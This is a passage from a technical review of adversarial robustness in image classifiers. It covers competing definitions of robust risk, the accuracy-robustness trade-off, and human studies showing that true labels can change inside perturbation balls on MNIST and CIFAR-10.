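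She proves a similar result for monotone conjunctions. If the rule lists $k$ bits and the attacker may flip one, the true function has a corrupted-instance risk of $(k+1)/2^k$, or 50% for three bits. A classifier that always answers 0 is wrong only on the strings that satisfy the rule, so its risk is $1/2^k$, or 12.5% for three bits. If the attacker may flip every bit, a constant classifier has the lowest corrupted-instance risk in any problem of this kind, while the true function still has the lowest error-region risk.

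In the parity problem, every string is one flip away from a different label, so the locally constant label assumption fails for every string. Gourdeau still considers the corrupted-instance risk suitable where there is a margin between the data and the class boundary, or where the functions to be learned are stable. She prefers the error-region risk where much of the data may lie near the boundary.

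### Robustness at every input

Under the prediction-change definition, if the features are real numbers, only a constant classifier has no adversarial examples anywhere in the input space. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove this in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*. Their proof is similar to the cat-to-truck argument that the true label cannot be constant in every ball. The prediction must change somewhere on the straight line between two inputs with different predictions, so at any radius some input has a neighbour with a different prediction in its ball.

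They illustrate this with a linear classifier fitted to five numbers: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class, 0.7 and 1 in the other. The fitted threshold is about 0.6946. Someone who tested only the training points would call the classifier robust at any radius below 0.0054, the distance from 0.7 to the threshold, but at the threshold itself the classifier is not robust at any radius.

Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that certifying robustness is futile and that a competition for verification tools, which samples its test points from datasets, reports robustness where there is none. These conclusions are too strong, because a proof that the prediction is constant in the ball around one photograph remains valid whatever the classifier does elsewhere. Izza and Marques-Silva respond to the objection that only inputs from the data distribution matter by arguing that an estimate of this distribution rests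 on a tiny fraction of the input space and makes other inputs unlikely but not impossible. This is a good reason not to extend a certificate from the tested points to all inputs, but it does not invalidate the certificate.

A perfect classifier has to change its answer where the true label changes, so the impossibility is not a defect of classifiers. Under the error-region definition, a perfect classifier is robust at every input. The corrupted-instance risk has a similar limit that depends on the data. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that if the balls around the data points overlap to form one connected region, no classifier can reach a risk of zero unless the true label is the same throughout.

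### Is the loss of accuracy an artefact?

Adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports that a normally trained CIFAR-10 network has an ordinary accuracy of 95.2%, 7.9 points above that of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, but a robust accuracy of only 3.5%. The threshold example suggests that ordinary accuracy may fall because training with copied labels pushes a classifier away from the truth near class boundaries. Suggala and colleagues call the trade-off between accuracy and robustness an illusion that arises from the definition.

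The best-known argument that the trade-off is real comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In their artificial problem the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input has one fairly reliable feature and many weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } 0.95\\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

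Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$, where $y$ is the label. When $\eta = 0.03$, a single feature predicts the label barely better than chance. But the average of $d = 10{,}000$ weak features has mean $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches $y$ more than 99% of the time.

An attacker who may shift every feature by $2\eta$, here 0.06, can move the mean of the weak features from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. This lowers the accuracy of a classifier that averages them from above 99% to below 1%. The reliable feature is either 1 or −1, so the shift hardly affects it, and a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attacker.

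Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can combine the advantages of both. If a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. This is because an attacked input of class +1 with a correct first feature looks exactly like an unaltered input of class −1 with a wrong first feature. A classifier that is right much more than 95% of the time must usually answer −1 to such inputs, and it cannot tell which of them an attacker has produced.

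The same reasoning shows that the attack changes the most probable class. With the numbers above, the weak features of a typical attacked input favour the new class by odds of about 66 million to one, while the first feature favours the old class by 19 to one. The Bayes classifier therefore outputs the new class and fails the robustness test. Raghunathan and colleagues object to the construction because researchers usually have in mind perturbations that do not change the Bayes classifier's output. If the true labels are the Bayes classifier's outputs, the problem is a many-dimensional version of the threshold example.

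#### Counting only perturbations that preserve the label

Suggala and colleagues define adversarial perturbations relative to a reference classifier $g$, for example human vision. Their conditions are essentially those that Petersen and Zech later adopted, with $g$ supplying the true label, so a perturbation that changes the label $g$ assigns does not count. Let $R(f)$ be the ordinary error and $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f)$ the share of inputs for which an adversarial perturbation exists, and suppose that training minimises $R(f) + \lambda R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f)$, where the weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of robustness. Suggala and colleagues prove that if $g$ is a Bayes classifier and training can choose any function, every minimiser is a Bayes classifier, whatever the weight, so the trade-off between accuracy and robustness disappears.

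The reference classifier has no adversarial examples relative to itself, because a perturbation counts only if it leaves its output unchanged. If the reference classifier is also a Bayes classifier, it has the lowest possible ordinary error, so it minimises both terms. The result follows almost directly from the definition and gives little information about whether training on real data will find such a classifier.

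They also show that when labels are copied, as in the older definition, the trade-off still disappears if almost no input has a point in its ball where the Bayes classifier's answer changes. This is the locally constant label assumption with the Bayes classifier's answer as the true label. If no Bayes classifier meets this condition, the minimisers are not Bayes classifiers once $\lambda$ is large enough. In the uneven threshold problem, for instance, the best threshold jumps from 0.5 to 0.6 once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.25.

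Suggala and colleagues checked this on points in a plane. The points filled two squares, each at a distance of 1 from the line between them, and 30% of the labels in each square were deliberately wrong. Linear classifiers trained on 100,000 points kept the lowest possible error, 0.3, at every radius up to 1. At larger radii, the error could rise above 0.3 if robustness had a large weight.

Adversarial examples still exist under the corrected definition. The paper describes a problem in which only a few features matter, and a linear classifier that also puts tiny weights on many irrelevant ones. The classifier's ordinary error is within 0.02 of the minimum, yet small perturbations that leave the reference label unchanged can fool it on at least 95% of inputs. The perturbations needed become smaller as the number of irrelevant features grows. Wrongly assuming that the label is constant around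 an input can therefore explain why a perfect classifier scores badly, but not all the fragility of imperfect classifiers.

The trade-off also returns if the reference classifier is not a Bayes classifier. Minimising ordinary error then favours the Bayes classifier, while minimising adversarial risk favours the reference, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two. This gives a possible defence of the construction of Tsipras and colleagues. They expect people to ignore small perturbations, and they suggest that models may beat people on some benchmarks by using brittle features that people do not respond to. If the reliable first feature stands for human judgement, the attack is label-preserving because it leaves that judgement unchanged, and it still fools the averaging classifier on about 95% of inputs. Of the two simple classifiers, the one that uses only the first feature has the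 lower combined risk when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.05.

Whether that trade-off is an artefact of the definition depends on how the true label is decided. If the true label is the most probable class, the attacked inputs really have changed class, and the trade-off is an artefact. If people decide the true label, predicting the labels in the data conflicts with agreeing with people on altered inputs, and changing the definition doesn't remove that conflict.

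#### A trade-off with true labels and too little data

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy even if every copied label is right, because it has too few examples to learn from. Raghunathan and colleagues showed this in 2019 with a staircase function. Most inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output is the nearest whole number. Small perturbations around a whole number leave the output unchanged, so the staircase function is perfectly accurate and robust.

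With 40 training points, ordinary training finds a straight line, which passes through the right value at every whole number, including those missing from the training set. Robust training has to fit a flat step around each training point, and the resulting function is inaccurate between those steps, so its error on ordinary inputs is higher even though every label is correct. The gap closes as the training set grows, and robust training eventually gives the lower error. Because the loss is convex, a failure to find the best solution cannot explain the result.

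Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, found the same effect in linear regression. For example, suppose the true output is $x_1 + x_3$ and the only training point is $(0,0,1)$, with output 1. Training selects the shortest weight vector that fits the data, which is $(0,0,1)$. If the altered point $(1,1,0)$, whose true output is also 1, is added, the shortest vector that fits both points is $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$. The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the second weight, which was correct, is now wrong by 0.5. If the variance of real inputs along the second direction is more than three times that along the first, adding the correctly labelled point increases the average squared error.

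They also tested a remedy called robust self-training. An ordinary model labels a large number of unlabelled inputs, and adversarial training then uses these together with the original data. For linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled inputs, they prove that this never raises the ordinary error and makes the robust error equal to the ordinary error. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled images and a radius of 8/255, it raised the ordinary accuracy of adversarial training from 87.3% to 91.8% and the robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary self-training on the same extra images reached 96.4%, so adversarial training still lowered ordinary accuracy, by 4.6 points instead of 7.9.

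For rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, they found that training on the worst of ten such changes raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9% and ordinary accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. These changes are large and visible, but a rotated picture of a cat is plainly still a picture of a cat.

The claim that the trade-off is an artefact is therefore too strong. The proofs show that the trade-off can arise from finite data when every label is true, and that it can persist with infinite data when labels change or the reference differs from the Bayes classifier. Raghunathan and colleagues cite Min and co-authors (2020), who found both patterns in one family of problems. The trade-off remained however much data there was when perturbations were large enough to change the true output, but with smaller perturbations it grew at first and then vanished as data increased.

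We cannot determine the cause from the drop on CIFAR-10 alone. The gap in ordinary accuracy narrows as the number of training images increases, which supports the finite-data explanation, but the conclusion that it would close completely is an extrapolation. The adversarially trained network also reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images. The copied labels are therefore consistent enough for one network to fit them, as far as the attack could detect, but they could still be wrong. Raghunathan and colleagues assume that people are both accurate and robust on these images, because the perturbations are supposed to be imperceptible.

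### When the original's label is the right answer

Diochnos and colleagues trace the corrupted-instance definition to work on learning with corrupted inputs, where an adversary damages the data before the classifier receives them. The definition therefore did not begin as a shortcut for labelling images.

Suppose the number in the threshold example is the pressure in a tank, and an alarm should sound at 0.5 or above. The real pressure is 0.48, but an attacker tampers with the signal so that the alarm system receives 0.52. The alarm should stay silent, because nothing in the tank has changed. If the attacker instead heats the tank until the pressure reaches 0.52, the alarm should sound. The system receives the same number in both cases, but the right answer differs, so it doesn't depend only on the number received. The fourth claim in the paradox, that a prediction equal to $c(x')$ is not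 an error, therefore fails when someone has falsified the reading.

This view explains the strange results in the table. If most pressures are below 0.5, an attacker can cause a wrong output in 20% of cases, and raising the alarm threshold to 0.6 reduces that to 8%. But the alarm then misses real dangers in 4% of all cases even when nobody tampers with it. If the attacker can shift the reading by more than 0.25, the worst-case risk is lower without a sensor. An engineer might reasonably act on either result, but only if attacks are common enough to justify designing for the worst case.

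The defence also changes how to interpret a score. When safe and dangerous tanks can produce the same reading, no alarm can always be right. In the uneven case the best attainable risk is 8%, and an alarm that reaches it cannot be improved. A robust accuracy below 100% then reflects both the classifier's mistakes and the information the attacker has destroyed, and only a comparison with the best attainable accuracy can separate the two.

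Whether the original's label is the right answer thus depends on what the attacker does. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish five sets of inputs that an attacker might be free to use:

| What the attacker may supply | Is there an original input? | What fixes the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A change to a given input that no person can detect | Yes | The original, which looks the same |
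| Any change to a given input that preserves its content | Yes | The content that must survive |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | Not necessarily | The input, or the facts behind it |
| Any input that carries a required content, such as a cat or working malware | Not necessarily | The required content |
| Any input at all | Not necessarily | The input itself |

The last column is an inference from their descriptions. Copying the original label is safe when the attacker is limited to undetectable or content-preserving changes, but a norm ball may not match that limit. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright detector. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers tolerate obvious changes as long as they can follow the fight. These changes fall far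 outside the usual norm balls, but the correct label stays the same because the pirate needs the video to keep showing the protected match.

In the other cases, there may be no original image whose label can be copied. Gilmer and colleagues consider an attacker who disguises himself as another person to deceive a face recognition system. They note that a starting point would make sense only if the system had seen the face before the disguise. The right answer is still the attacker's own identity, even if every human observer would name the person he imitates. As with the falsified pressure reading, the right answer is a fact about the world that the image does not determine, but here it depends on who is wearing the disguise and not on an earlier image.

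An attack on a photograph can also fit either description. Someone might alter the file after it leaves the camera and before it reaches a classifier. If the classifier's job is to report what stood in front of the camera, the original label is still right, even if the altered file now shows something else. If its job is to report what the file shows, the right label depends on the altered image. Croce and colleagues justify the RobustBench radii by the expectation that labels stay the same, not because the measurements are corrupted, and people can check that expectation by looking at the perturbed images.

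## Whether true labels change at the perturbation sizes in use

Researchers have tested the locally constant label assumption by measuring the distances between images of different classes, and by altering images and asking people what they see. The results seem to conflict. The distances between classes are larger than the assumption requires, yet people sometimes see a new class in an altered image that is still within the perturbation ball around the original.

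### The distance between classes

The assumption requires images of different classes to be more than $2r$ apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked this in four datasets. For every training and test image, they used an exact search in the maximum norm to find the nearest training image with a different label. The datasets included SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains photographs from some of the ImageNet classes.

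| Dataset | Radius $r$ | $2r$ | Smallest gap within the training set | Smallest gap from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every gap is larger than $2r$, though for SVHN only by a factor of 1.5. The radii for MNIST and Restricted ImageNet are smaller than usual, but the gaps also exceed $2r$ at radii of 0.3 for MNIST and 4/255 for ImageNet. At 0.4, a radius that some MNIST defences are claimed to withstand, the balls around two training digits of different classes overlap.

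Yang and colleagues first set aside one SVHN picture that appears twice with different labels and another that is very noisy. They also set aside three pairs of duplicates and two noisy pictures from Restricted ImageNet. A picture with two labels breaks the assumption even at a radius of zero, but three of SVHN's 73,257 images are too few to noticeably affect robust accuracy.

Yang and colleagues conclude from these gaps that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict on such data, and they prove that a suitably smooth classifier could achieve both. Their definition of robustness uses the copied label. The measurements show that such a classifier would be consistent on the sampled images, but not that its predictions in the rest of the ball would be correct.

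The true label must change somewhere on the line between a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a truck that are 0.212 apart. If it changes at the midpoint, the balls of radius 0.031 around the two photographs don't reach the change. If it changes 0.02 from the cat, the cat's ball contains images that are no longer cats, even though the nearest photograph of anything else is 0.212 away. The distance between the photographs is the same in both cases, so we cannot use it to determine whether the true label is constant within each ball.

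The maximum norm also makes photographs look well separated for a reason mostly unrelated to their content. A gap of 0.212 means that at least one of the 3,072 colour values differs by 54 steps or more. Two almost identical photographs would be this far apart if one had a single bright speck. An attacker instead changes thousands of values by a few steps each, in a coordinated pattern. Real photographs almost never differ in that way, so we can learn little from the distances between them about what such a pattern can do.

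Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that a sample cannot establish how close the classes come in the underlying distribution. They argue that close pairs must at least be rare, because the test sets contain none. This argument is sound for new photographs. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within 0.062 of a training image of another class, so with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 10,000 new test images would. But the assumption also covers the perturbed images around each photograph, which the dataset does not label.

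### Digits that change class inside the ball

To learn the true labels of perturbed images, someone has to make the images and show them to people. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues did this for MNIST in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), and the same five researchers, with Tramèr as first author, extended the work in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They were looking for invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the true label changes but the model's prediction does not.

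Their search, which doesn't use a model, starts from a test digit, say an 8. It makes many versions of the training digits from other classes by rotating them by up to 20 degrees, shifting them by up to 6 of the 28 pixels, shearing them by up to 20% or resizing them by up to 50%. Such transformations rarely change which digit a person sees. The search then picks the version closest to the 8, which might be a 3 that covers most of the same pixels.

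In the maximum norm, the search then moves every pixel of the 8 towards the 3 by as much as the radius allows, either 0.3 or 0.4. It also uses only pairs of digits that look convincing, so a 1 always becomes a 7 or a 4. In the $L_0$ norm, which counts changed pixels, the search groups the pixels that differ strongly into clusters and tries every combination of clusters. A generative model trained to produce digits then scores the resulting images to find those that look most like real ones. This removes superficial changes, such as extra pixels at the bottom of the 3, and halves the number of altered pixels. The successful images differ from their originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average.

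One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit on each pixel. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered.

| Type of alteration | Digits to which people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| $L_0$, automatic | 55% |
| Maximum norm 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| Maximum norm 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Maximum norm 0.4, automatic | 37% |
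| Maximum norm 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The evaluators were reliable on unaltered digits. All of them agreed on 98 of the 100, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

The stated criterion for a new label is that at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on it. For the $L_0$ images, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 changed labels, 34 unchanged and 18 without consensus, which adds up to 107, although there were only 100 images. Jacobsen and colleagues give 55 changed labels in their table but 48 in their text, which brings the total to 100. For the maximum norm at 0.3, they give 21 in the table and 14 in the text. The larger numbers probably follow a looser criterion and count every digit whose most common answer changed. Even 14% is far too many for an assumption that is supposed to hold for almost every input.

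These results also show that labels can change within a ball even when the classes are separated. At a radius of 0.3, the MNIST classes are separated, because the distance between them, 0.737, is more than twice the radius, but people saw a new digit in at least 14 of 100 balls.

All the percentages are lower bounds on the share of balls in which the label changes, since a failed search does not prove that the ball contains no other digit. These bounds can be loose, since at 0.4 a person with an image editor succeeded more than twice as often as the automatic search. Jacobsen and colleagues also found that some pairs of classes are much easier to turn into each other than others, so a radius that is safe for one digit may be too large for another.

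### What robust models answer

Tramèr and colleagues tested six published or standard models on the successfully altered digits and compared the models' answers with the new human labels. The table shows this agreement alongside the models' robust accuracy, which counts the original label as correct.

| Model | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
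|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Defence against changes to a few pixels | 8% | 19% | 0% | 27% |
| Analysis by Synthesis (ABS) | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean norm | 1% | 5% | 0% | 19% |
| Adversarial training, maximum norm 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary ABS, which first turns pixels black or white | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The two models with high robust accuracy at 0.3 got all of these digits wrong. But only 21 digits changed label at 0.3, so the undefended network's 33% is just seven digits. In the 2019 version of the study, the undefended network also got none of them right, and on the $L_0$ digits it agreed with people slightly less often than two of the defended models did. How much worse robust models are than ordinary ones therefore depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison.

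A second experiment gives better evidence that robust training is the cause. Tramèr and colleagues trained the same architecture at a series of radii from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people fell as the training radius grew, and even training at radii below 0.1 lowered it. A model trained at 0.4 reached 90% robust accuracy at that radius, even though a person could usually turn one digit into another within the same limit.

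#### A certificate for the wrong label

They also tested a certified model whose developers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 87% at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the certificate, but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

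These scores match those of a classifier that never changes its answer. People gave a new label to 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones, so such a classifier would be right on the remaining 63% and 12%. The proof is correct, but it applies to the corrupted-instance definition. Under the error-region definition, the model's robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.4 is at most about 12%, allowing for sampling error in a test of 50 images.

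#### Why the training data did not prevent it

A model can ignore a change that turns a 3 into an 8 and still do well on ordinary digits. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the image. MNIST pixels are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so rounding loses almost nothing on ordinary digits and removes almost any perturbation smaller than 0.5. It also removes grey strokes that a person can see clearly. If someone adds such strokes to a 1 to make a 4, the classifier receives the original 1.

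Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the general mechanism with an artificial problem. The true label is the sign of a feature $x_1$, which is either 1/2 or −1/2. A second feature $x_2$ is either 1 or −1 and normally has little to do with the label, but the dataset's curators have removed unusual inputs, and in the remaining data $x_2$ matches the label about 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ then has a robust accuracy of about 95% against changes of up to 0.99 per feature, because no such change can flip the sign of $x_2$. But changes of this size can always flip the sign of $x_1$, and therefore the true label, so every input has a point within this radius that the classifier gets wrong.

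For MNIST, they suggest that the number of bright pixels is such a feature. It should have little bearing on whether a digit is an 8, but because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, it predicts 8s fairly well and remains predictive under perturbations of 0.4. Training on rotated and shifted digits weakened such shortcuts and made the models agree with human labels more often. Models trained at large radii still agreed with people less often than the undefended network did.

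### From digits to photographs

MNIST is unusually favourable to this attack because the radii of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten and thirteen times 8/255, and two digits can differ by a single stroke. Tramèr and colleagues chose the dataset because it was the only one on which models had become robust to large perturbations, and they expect the same trade-off on other datasets once such models exist for them.

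Their examples from ImageNet show that a norm can be a poor measure of whether a change matters. In one photograph they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change of Euclidean size 19. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible. For such a photograph, any radius that requires a model to ignore the noise also requires it to ignore the pineapple. But 19 is well outside the range in use. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a maximum-norm radius of 4/255 allows a Euclidean change of at most about 6.

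The other cases they collect use perturbations closer to those in current practice, but still larger. Co and co-authors (2018) used a perturbation of 16/255 to make a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. Sharif and co-authors (2018) reliably misled human labellers on CIFAR-10 at 25/255. At 32/255, Tsipras and colleagues could blend one CIFAR-10 class into another, and the assumption is clearly unsafe at that radius, which some defences have used in training. These cases don't show whether true labels change at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet.

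### Showing people the attacked images

There is direct evidence for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, up from the previous best of 71.07%. They then showed people the attacked images that the network had misclassified.

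They estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of the attacked images, and that people therefore score about 90% on the benchmark. In one example, a CIFAR-10 horse no longer looks like a horse to people after AutoAttack alters it. They call such images invalid and conclude that researchers should change the attacks to produce only images that still fit their labels.

Bartoldson and colleagues describe the study as small-scale, so the 10% is a rough figure, and it applies to only one network. They cite Gaziv and co-authors (2023), who found that images made to fool robust networks mislead people more easily than images made to fool ordinary ones. In an earlier study, images made to fool ordinary networks misled people only when they had little time to look. The share of invalid images may therefore rise as networks become more robust, even if the radius stays the same.

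#### How much of the remaining error this explains

A robust accuracy of 74% leaves 26 percentage points of error. If the 10% is a share of all attacked test images, as the comparison with a human score of 90% requires, changed labels could account for up to 10 of these points, and at least 16 would still be real errors by the network. If the 10% is a share of only the images that fooled the network, changed labels would account for less than 3 points.

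Ten points is an upper limit for two reasons. An image that no longer looks like a horse may not look like the class the network predicted, and if it looks like no recognizable class, neither label is right. Replacing the invalid image may also not help, because the same ball could contain another image that still shows a horse and that the network misclassifies.

Label changes can also make the reported score too high. If an image is among the 74% that pass but the ball around it contains a point showing a different class, the network is wrong to keep the original label there. AutoAttack doesn't search for such errors. The MNIST experiments did, and found many. The number of these errors at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is unknown, so robust accuracy measured against true labels could be above or below 74%.

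The same calculation for ImageNet would need people to label images attacked at a radius of 4/255. The CIFAR-10 share does not apply to ImageNet, where the radius is half as large and the images contain about fifty times as many values.

#### Is 90% a ceiling?

Bartoldson and colleagues found the number 90 in a second way. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted a formula for the loss $L$ in terms of the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training images $D$:

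$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and $E$ is the loss that remains. In their version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over $10^{21}$ for their best network.

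They take the match with the human score as support for the claim that perfect robustness is impossible, but this goes further than the evidence. The prediction extends a fitted curve across nine orders of magnitude, and a network can beat people when the score uses labels copied from the original images. The certified MNIST model did so, giving the original label for 96% of the altered digits when people gave it for at most 63%. If the CIFAR-10 classes are as well separated as Yang and colleagues measured, some classifier could score 100% on these test images, but only by giving the wrong answer on every invalid image.

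### A bound derived from uncertain labels

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that classes only appear separate because datasets give each image exactly one label. Taking and compressing a photograph destroys information, and what looks like a cat may be the back of a dog. They point to CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set labeled by many people, who disagreed on more than a third of the images. This shows that the true label of some photographs is uncertain before anyone alters them, but not how many of those photographs a small perturbation would move into another class.

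To get a number, Zhang and Sun let every input pass its label on, evenly, to all points in its ball. This blurs the distribution of each class, and they prove that the blurred distribution $q$ has a Bayes error at least as large as the original. They then estimate the unavoidable robust error as

$$\zeta = \int_{K} q(x)\,dx + \int_{X \setminus K}\Big(1-\max_k q(k \mid x)\Big)\,q(x)\,dx,$$

where $X$ is the whole input space and $K$ is the set of points whose ball reaches regions with different most probable classes. The first term counts everything near a class boundary as lost, and the second adds the uncertainty that remains elsewhere. For CIFAR-10 the result is an upper limit of 67.49% on robust accuracy, at a radius of only 2/255. The best certified accuracy they cite is 62.84%, from 2023.

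The limit is hard to reconcile with the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues measured at 8/255. A classifier that is robust at 8/255 is also robust at 2/255, since the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. Both results can hold only if AutoAttack missed successful perturbations for at least 6.5% of all test images.

More likely, the formula overstates the error because it allows for the perturbation twice. Suppose half of all inputs are 0, with label A, and half are 2.5, with label B, and the perturbation radius is 1. A classifier with its threshold at 1.25 correctly labels every point within 1 of either input, so its robust error is zero. The formula first spreads the inputs evenly over the intervals from −1 to 1 and from 1.5 to 3.5. It then counts every point within 1 of the other interval as an error. These points make up a quarter of each interval, so the formula gives an error of 25%.

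This flaw cannot produce the CIFAR-10 figure by itself, because the distance between the closest training images of different classes is 27 times a radius of 2/255. Most of the overlap must come from how Zhang and Sun estimate the class distributions. They use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump of probability on each sampled image and adds the bumps up. In a space with 3,072 dimensions, the images are so sparse that the overlap depends heavily on how wide the bumps are. The 67.49% is therefore weak evidence about how often the labels of real photographs change.

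Zhang and Sun distinguish the copied label from the true one. Their formula above applies to the usual evaluation, which ignores the neighbours' labels. They also define a stricter form of robustness that requires the right answer at every neighbour, so any input whose label is even slightly uncertain counts as a failure. On Moons, an artificial problem with two overlapping crescents, the stricter definition lowered certified accuracy from 84.24% to less than one in ten million. They suggest that researchers may need to rethink the requirement.

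### Errors that no relabelling would remove

Even on the least favourable reading of the CIFAR-10 study, most of the remaining robust error is due to the networks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose an explanation for this error in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They study the set of all images to which a network assigns a given class with more than 90% confidence. To sample from this set, they start with random noise and change the pixels step by step until the network confidently classifies the image as, for example, a cat.

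They measure how many dimensions these samples fill with the participation ratio,

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary along a single line and 3,072 if they vary equally in every direction of CIFAR-10's image space. For an ordinary network with a robust accuracy of 0%, it is about 3,060. For the photographs of a class, it is about 10. Most of the network's "cats" look like noise to a person. If the set of supposed cats extends in nearly every direction, a photograph of a dog is never far from it, and a small perturbation is enough to get there.

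The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have class sets of lower dimension, and this holds across 18 networks. In the most robust ones, the participation ratio averages about 250. For a few classes it drops to between 80 and 140, and the samples for those classes begin to look recognisably like horses, dogs and deer.

The evidence is correlational, and the measured dimension is not independent of how easily the network is fooled. The search starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident, so if a tiny change is enough, the samples remain almost as varied as the original noise. A high dimension is then partly another sign that the network is easy to fool. A toy calculation that treats the class set as an ellipsoid supports the geometric idea, but the distances it gives are still larger than the usual perturbation radius. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072,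 its expected squared distance from a random image drops from about 500 to about 50, while a perturbation of 8/255 in every value has a squared length of 3.

Comparing the samples with photographs also exaggerates the difference from human vision. People recognise a cat under noise, so the images a person would call a cat extend in every direction around each photograph. A fair comparison would use that larger set, which is much harder to sample. Results are also more mixed beyond the 18 networks. Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested 144 models on 105 benchmarks and found that average alignment with human vision correlates only weakly with robustness under AutoAttack. They measured alignment through neural and behavioural data, so their result does not directly test the claim about dimension.

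Salvatore and colleagues score robustness against the original label and write that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. This claim is too strong for the most robust networks, since their sample includes the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, whose attacked images did mislead people. The claim is nearly right for ordinary networks. When a network fails on every attacked image and classifies noise as a cat, copying labels from the original images can explain very little of its failure.

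The two findings are consistent, because an attacker has to make a picture look less like a horse to fool a network that has learned something like a human concept of a horse. Label changes therefore account for little of the error of weak models, but their share grows as models get stronger.

### Graphs and text

Outside images, small edits often change the right answer. Zhang and Sun mention an attacker who evades a spam filter by deleting the word "just", which leaves the message as spam. Deleting "not" from a film review is an equally small edit, but it can reverse the verdict. Kaushik and co-authors (2019) asked people to change the meaning of documents with as few edits as possible. Contrast sets use such pairs of original and edited examples as test data, and a model passes only if its answer changes when the right answer does. Gosch and co-authors (2023) examine the problem for graphs,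 where an attacker adds or removes links. If a node's class depends on its neighbours and it has only two, replacing one link can remove half of the evidence for its label. A person cannot check a graph by looking at it, as they could a photograph, so it is easier to miss that the right label has changed.

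## Smoothness as an ideal for image classifiers

Researchers who work on images often treat smoothness as a goal, because a model whose output changes gradually seems hard to fool with a small perturbation. With text, a small edit sometimes should change a classifier's answer, as when someone deletes "not" from a film review. Image researchers also use "smoothness" for at least four properties, and a classifier can have some of them without the others.

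### Four properties called smoothness

A classifier for two classes usually computes a score $f(x)$, a single number, and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. With more classes, it computes one score for each and picks the highest. "Smooth" can mean any of the following:

- The predicted class is constant in the perturbation ball around $x$.
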